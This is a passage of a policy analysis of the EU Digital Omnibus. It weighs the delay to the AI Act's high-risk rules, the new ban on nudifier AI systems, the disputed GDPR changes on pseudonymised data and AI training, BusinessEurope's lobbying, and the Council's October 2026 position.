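The forklift driver faces a gap until 2028, mostly because of the delay. The AI Act's requirements for machinery had not started to apply when the co-legislators moved it, and under the new dates they would not have applied before August 2028 anyway. The move adds the risk that the Commission finishes late or leaves something out. Ståhl and Romani were right to ask for a timetable and milestones well before the deadline. The list of requirements that the Commission must carry over concerns manufacturers and does not include the AI Act's duties for employers who use high-risk systems, such as informing workers about them beforehand.

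### The ban on "nudifier" applications

The co-legislators added a prohibition the Commission had not proposed. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that create realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material.

Both bans apply to providers that intend their system to produce such material. They also apply if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this, such as filters or training the system to refuse. A general image generator therefore remains legal if its safeguards are adequate. People and organisations that use AI systems break the law only if they set out to make the prohibited material.

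Hardly anyone objected to the aim of the new prohibition. The digital-rights groups called the harms real and severe. But they complained that the co-legislators had added the ban to a file the Commission had presented as technical simplification, even though the Act has its own procedure for reviewing its bans.

### Longer delay, thinner public records

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* summarises a joint analysis of the law by those groups, including EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty International. Their main objection, which Liberties had raised in 2025, was that delaying the duties also delays the protections. They also thought the delay set a precedent, and that companies that lose an argument over a new law may try to have it reopened before it applies.

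The delay's effects could last longer than 16 months, which strengthens the first objection. Under the European Union regulation, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its provider significantly changes the design, and further copies of the same model are exempt on the same terms. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years. The AI Act had such a clause from the start, but the postponement gives companies 16 more months to bring systems to market under it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

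The groups were relieved that registration had survived, but regretted the shorter entries in the public database. For a system that its provider has judged not to be high-risk, the law deletes the list of countries where the system is available and the short summary of the provider's reasons, which an outsider would most want to check. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but researchers and the people affected by the system cannot see it in the database.

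The groups also worried that machinery law would overlook how AI affects the pace of work and the monitoring of staff. This concern seems less serious, because software that monitors workers or allocates their tasks can still be high-risk under the employment heading of Annex III.

### Did missing standards justify the delay?

Caroli pointed out that the AI Act could legally apply without the standards, which are voluntary. She considered the lack of national authorities to enforce it a more substantial problem. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) quoted the head of TIC Council, an association of testing and certification companies, as saying that many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline to designate these authorities. Without them, no outside assessor could get approval to check AI systems. B9+ estimated that the approval process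 took about a year.

The shortage of assessors mattered most for regulated products and biometric systems. A developer of recruitment software could have assessed its own product in August 2026, but it would have been less confident that an authority would agree, and its costs would have been about a third higher by the Commission's estimate.

However, the standards did not arrive in time. On 1 September 2026, Vera Lúcia Raposo wrote in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that CEN and CENELEC were still working on them. Under the original date, Annex III companies would have had to start complying without them. The business groups were right about this, and some delay for Annex III was reasonable. The case for delaying Annex I is weaker, since its original date was a year away when the co-legislators postponed it.

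The length of the delay is harder to defend with evidence because the Commission skipped the impact assessment and so published no full comparison of a conditional start, fixed dates and a separate quick amendment.

The new dates may also be too early for the companies that wanted them. If a standard takes a year to implement, as BDI estimated, companies would need the Annex III standards by the beginning of December 2026 to be ready on time. Official guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due even later, by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules start. BusinessEurope complained in 2025 that six months between guidelines and duties was too short.

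Raposo thought the co-legislators had mostly postponed the AI Act's problems, which in her view lie in its design. The standards are supposed to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that suits one may be close to useless in another. The law's simpler assessment procedure depends on approved assessors who can work under several product laws, and they are scarce. She welcomed the nudifier ban as proof that the EU can fix a specific problem when it chooses to. Unlike the digital-rights groups, she wanted the co-legislators to do more for innovation, and she argued that rules this complex favour companies with the most lawyers and money.

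Her account understates the changes to machinery and to the definition of a safety component, which go beyond timing. The law also requires the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of particular product laws, which could make the standards less general. But these are supposed to build on standards that CEN and CENELEC had not yet finished.

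## The data protection changes and the demand for deeper cuts

The data omnibus contained the changes that critics disliked most. BusinessEurope asked for hardly anything on the GDPR in July 2025, but by January 2026 its requests filled four pages.

BusinessEurope (2026) published its demands for deeper cuts on 22 January in its *Omnibook*, a table of almost 140 regulatory burdens in ten policy areas, each with a suggested remedy. The table combines three batches from 2025, and its subjects range from carbon tariffs to the information insurers must give customers. By the federation's own count, 60% of the suggestions go well beyond reporting and administrative requirements. Critics who call burden reduction a euphemism for deregulation could cite that figure.

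The GDPR entry relies on a court ruling from September 2025, so it probably comes from the December batch. That would explain why several of its requests closely match what the Commission proposed in November.

### What BusinessEurope wanted from the GDPR

The Commission had already proposed to limit breach reports to high-risk cases, to let companies refuse abusive requests for data and to cut some privacy notices. BusinessEurope supported these changes and asked for more:

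- companies could also refuse a request, or charge for it, if answering took disproportionate effort compared with the actual risk to the person;
- a corporate group that certified its own safeguards could presume that it may send data to its offices outside the EU;
- data protection authorities would have to advise companies on risks before those risks became severe;
- the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities sit, would have to check that its guidelines are feasible before adopting them;
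- a company that met the AI Act's due diligence duties could lawfully let software take decisions about people, provided it pursued a legitimate interest.

BusinessEurope's last and most far-reaching request concerns Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that software takes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. The article allows these decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law permits them or if the person explicitly consents. BusinessEurope complained that some authorities never accept an automated decision as "necessary" when a human could make it, which blocks services such as automated claims processing. The Commission's proposal dealt with that complaint, but BusinessEurope also wanted the AI Act to count as a law that permits automated decisions.

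The AI Act, though, mostly regulates how a provider builds and tests a system, while Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person whom a particular company turns down. A system that settles car insurance claims is not on the Annex III list, so few AI Act duties would apply. For systems that are on the list, the duties do not start until December 2027.

The Omnibook also describes what BusinessEurope regards as misuse of the right to obtain one's own data. Its first example is people who use the right to gather evidence for litigation, "for instance in employment disputes". In November, noyb had given the example of an employee claiming unpaid hours. The Commission's staff had replied that they had other cases in mind, but BusinessEurope's example covers this one. BusinessEurope wrote that the number of requests grows every year and that small firms struggle to answer them, but gave no figures.

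### Personal data for everyone, or only for some?

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so changing the definition affects every other rule in it. The dispute is about pseudonymised data, where codes replace names and someone holds the key. Some argue that such data is personal for everyone, because somebody can reverse the codes. Others argue that it is personal only for those who can realistically identify the people in it, and the Commission wanted to write this view into the definition.

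BusinessEurope argued that this would merely codify a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice (case C-413/23 P). The case began with the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on its decision. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. Several people complained that nobody had told them their comments would be shared with Deloitte.

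The Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. If the coding prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the Board's duty to tell people that Deloitte would receive their data depended on whether the Board itself could identify them, which it could.

Suppose a hospital sends coded patient records to an analytics firm and keeps the key. The records remain personal data for the hospital, which must protect them and tell patients who receives them. If the firm has no realistic way to identify the patients, the records are probably not personal data for the firm, and the GDPR would not govern how it uses them. If the firm also has pharmacy data with matching dates and postcodes, it may be able to identify them, and then the GDPR applies to the firm too.

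The Commission's proposal and the ruling agree up to this point, but they differ when the firm sells the records to an insurer that can recognise its own customers in them. The Commission's explanatory text, which appears with the Council's edits in the compromise text of 21 May 2026, would make the records personal data "only for those third parties", in this case the insurer. The Court took a stricter view in a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers. It held that if a garage can trace a car's owner from the number, the number is personal data for the garage and, indirectly, for the manufacturer that supplied it. The Court relied on that judgment in the Deloitte case. By the same reasoning, the analytics firm would be handling personal data when it sold the records.

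BusinessEurope is therefore right about the principle, but the proposal does more than codify the ruling. The EU's data protection authorities also opposed the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

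BusinessEurope's better argument is that if the rule exists only in case law, a small company has to read the judgments or pay someone who has. The federation also asked how citizens could rely on their rights if those depended on "abstract possibilities rather than realistic risks". But a test that depends on each company's abilities creates a similar problem, because a patient cannot know what other data the analytics firm holds and so cannot tell whether the GDPR applies to it.

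### Training AI without consent

A company needs a legal ground, such as consent or legitimate interest, for every use of personal data. To rely on legitimate interest, it must pursue a lawful aim, need the data for that aim, and check that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own interest. AI developers prefer this ground because they cannot realistically get consent from everyone whose words appear in a huge collection of web pages.

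BusinessEurope asked the co-legislators to "reaffirm" legitimate interest as a ground for AI training. It has a better case here than on the definition. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that providers already often rely on this ground, although lawyers dispute whether they may. The European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest can be a valid ground, depending on the case.

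Schrems warned in September 2026 that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). Two days after the Council approved its own version of the clause in October, he called it "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI*. noyb argued that any use of personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, even if the data was decades old or came from people who had never been the company's customers.

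"Automatically" is probably too strong. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the legal ground is still Article 6 of the GDPR, with a right to object. Article 6 requires the company to weigh its interest against people's rights. The explanatory text that the Council was discussing in May lists what should count, including what people could reasonably expect. Someone who wrote on a forum in 2009, for example, could hardly have expected the post to be used to train a chatbot. The list also includes whether the developer respects technical signals against AI use.

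noyb has a stronger point about safeguards. The Council's clause refers to the existing right to object and the existing duty to take protective measures, both of which would apply anyway. The May text had mentioned an "unconditional" right to object, whereas the existing right, as noyb notes, covers only specific cases. The clause would also change how disputes start. At present a company has to argue that AI training can qualify as a legitimate interest, but under the new clause the law would already accept that it can.

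Large data sets also contain sensitive information, for example about health or religion, even when the developer did not want it. Under the May text, a developer that had taken steps to avoid such data could process any that remained. It would have to erase the data on finding it or, if that meant rebuilding the model, keep the data out of the model's output. The exception would not cover sensitive information that users type into a chatbot.

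### BusinessEurope's quarrel with the Council

Member states began opposing the new definition in February 2026. BusinessEurope's *Ensuring Effective Burden Reduction in the Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 19 March after a Council meeting on 27 February, defended the definition. It also defended looser rules on automated decisions and a broad understanding of scientific research, which would make it easier for companies to reuse data. BusinessEurope argued that removing these changes would favour companies that can absorb regulatory complexity. Schrems had argued the opposite, and the Commission had no estimate that could show who was right.

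BusinessEurope wanted the co-legislators to remove one provision, on automated consent signals, which are browser settings for refusing tracking. Websites would have to respect a refusal for at least six months. Rudl describes the provision as the only part of the package that civil society welcomed. BusinessEurope wanted a "thorough, evidence-based review" before the EU imposed any such duty, covering among other things whether the signals would work and how they would affect companies.

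In BusinessEurope's open letter of 27 May, *Europe pioneered digital regulation. Now it is time to pioneer regulatory maturity* (2026), Beyrer wrote that the Council was reducing the omnibus to "a symbolic change". He accused the Council of a "logical inconsistency", writing that it had removed the new definition and the AI training clause because they lacked an impact assessment but had kept the consent signals, which lacked one too.

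The complaint about the consent signals was fair at the time. Twelve days later, the member states' ambassadors discussed the signals and "the absence of impact assessment in this regard", according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Beyrer was less accurate about AI training, since the explanatory text the Council had circulated six days before his letter still accepted legitimate interest as a possible ground. BusinessEurope was also inconsistent in demanding a thorough review of the consent signals while being content for the co-legislators to change the definition of personal data without one.

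Beyrer also wrote in his letter that the cost of GDPR compliance "may reach" €500,000 for small and medium-sized companies and €10 million for larger organisations, citing Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. On that wording the figures are upper limits, and Beyrer did not specify whether they are yearly costs. They are a poor guide to costs for the businesses he used as examples, such as a bookshop that analyses its sales or a gym that tracks attendance, since few bookshops could afford to spend €500,000 on data protection.

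Business opposition hardened in June. On 22 June the Council presidency asked the ambassadors to approve a negotiating text. Two days later Svenskt Näringsliv, BusinessEurope's Swedish member, published *Näringslivets uppmaning till medlemsstaterna*, an appeal from business to the member states to stop the text, and called for a fresh start that would restore the Commission's original ambition. Seven months earlier, BusinessEurope had urged the co-legislators to persist with the package.

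In July Martynas Barysas, head of BusinessEurope's internal market department, told Politico that burden reduction was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks, according to The Next Web's *Europe torched its own rulebook to please business*. He was speaking about the whole simplification drive. Inertia explains little in the case of the data omnibus, since the Council's working group had met seven times between January and mid-June and had received five compromise texts. Many governments did not want what the Commission had proposed.

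### The Council's position of October 2026

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

| | Commission, November 2025 | BusinessEurope | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Depends on who can identify the person | In favour | Definition unchanged, new rules on pseudonymisation |
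| AI training | Legitimate interest can be enough | In favour | Legitimate interest can be enough |
| Cookies without consent | For several low-risk purposes | In favour | For several low-risk purposes |
| Automated consent signals | Websites must respect them | Against | Rejected |
| Incident reports | One EU entry point | One report to one authority | National entry points |

BusinessEurope lost on the definition, though less completely than the table suggests. In May the Council had already planned to ask the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on when the people in coded data stop being identifiable to a recipient. Under the Council's explanatory text, companies would judge this by their "actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities", and BusinessEurope used almost the same words to summarise the Court's ruling. The June text also covered recipients who pass coded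 data on to someone able to identify the people in it. But the Commission had wanted to set technical criteria in a binding act, which carries more legal weight than an opinion, and the board that would write the opinion had opposed the new definition.

BusinessEurope got most of what it wanted on cookies. The Omnibook asked the EU either to move the cookie rule into the GDPR or to exempt low-risk uses, such as security and visitor statistics, from consent. The Council chose exemptions. Users will probably see somewhat fewer banners, but they will not be able to refuse all tracking in one place. A website would have to wait four months before asking for consent again. Germany thought this was a month too long and had also wanted an impact assessment of the cookie changes.

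The Council moved furthest from BusinessEurope on incident reporting. It wants national entry points, so a company operating in several countries may still have to deal with several systems, although the Council also wants common rules for cross-border incidents.

Even so, the outcome was more than "symbolic". The presidency's June text already amended 14 articles of the GDPR, and by October the Council's position included the AI training clause that Beyrer had considered lost.

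### The stalled talks in Parliament

The Parliament and the Council cannot start negotiating until the Parliament has a position. Its members tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy. As of October, the Parliament was expected to settle its position in February 2027. The data omnibus will therefore miss the target national leaders set in March, when they asked for agreement on all pending omnibuses before the end of 2026.

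February may also be too early. On 7 December the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv reported that the talks in the Parliament had paused because of divisions within the European People's Party, the largest group. A year earlier the group had hoped to adopt the package quickly. Svenskt Näringsliv follows the proposal closely, but it is also a party to the dispute, and at the same time it announced seven amendments that the Nordic business organisations want.

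Other groups were also still lobbying the Parliament. On 19 November, a year after the proposal, a broad coalition urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification, according to *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) by LDH, the French human rights league. On 3 December, four press publishers' organisations warned that news titles that depend on advertising could lose up to 90% of their advertising revenue under the consent rules, according to EPC's *European press publishers warn Digital Omnibus consent rules could cut ad revenue* (2026). That figure is the publishers' own worst case. Like BusinessEurope, they wanted legislators to assess the impact of the consent rules first.

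### A labour market omnibus

BusinessEurope was meanwhile asking for the same method in employment law. In February 2026 it called for a "labour market omnibus" covering five areas of law, including pay transparency, platform work and working time. Alberto Alemanno, a law professor, criticised the plan in *BusinessEurope wants a "labour market omnibus"* (2026). He founded The Good Lobby, which campaigns for more equal access to policymakers.

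According to Alemanno, BusinessEurope wanted to freeze the Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, and to apply its reporting duty only to employers with at least 1,000 workers, instead of 100. It also wanted to end employers' duty to record working hours, which the Court of Justice requires because workers cannot otherwise prove how long they worked. This would affect the same employee noyb worried about, whose employer might refuse to hand over the record of hours under the Omnibook's proposals and, without the recording duty, might not keep one at all.

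Alemanno wrote that the EU was dismantling decades of regulation for a gain of 0.07% of its GDP, which he described as the Commission's own figure. That is roughly €13 billion a year, about ten times what the Commission expects the digital omnibus to save, so the figure probably covers the whole simplification drive. It cannot include the labour proposals, which the Commission had not yet made. He also complained that the omnibuses skip public consultation. That is wrong for the digital omnibus, on which the Commission consulted several times, though it did skip the full impact assessment.

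His main argument, which does not depend on the number, is that a company can estimate the cost of a law before it applies, but nobody can measure the benefits until afterwards. Lobbyists who attack a law between its adoption and its start date therefore face little opposing evidence. This applies to both pay transparency and the AI Act's high-risk rules. Employers can answer that they have to spend the money before the start date, so a review that waits for evidence of the benefits comes too late to spare them the cost.
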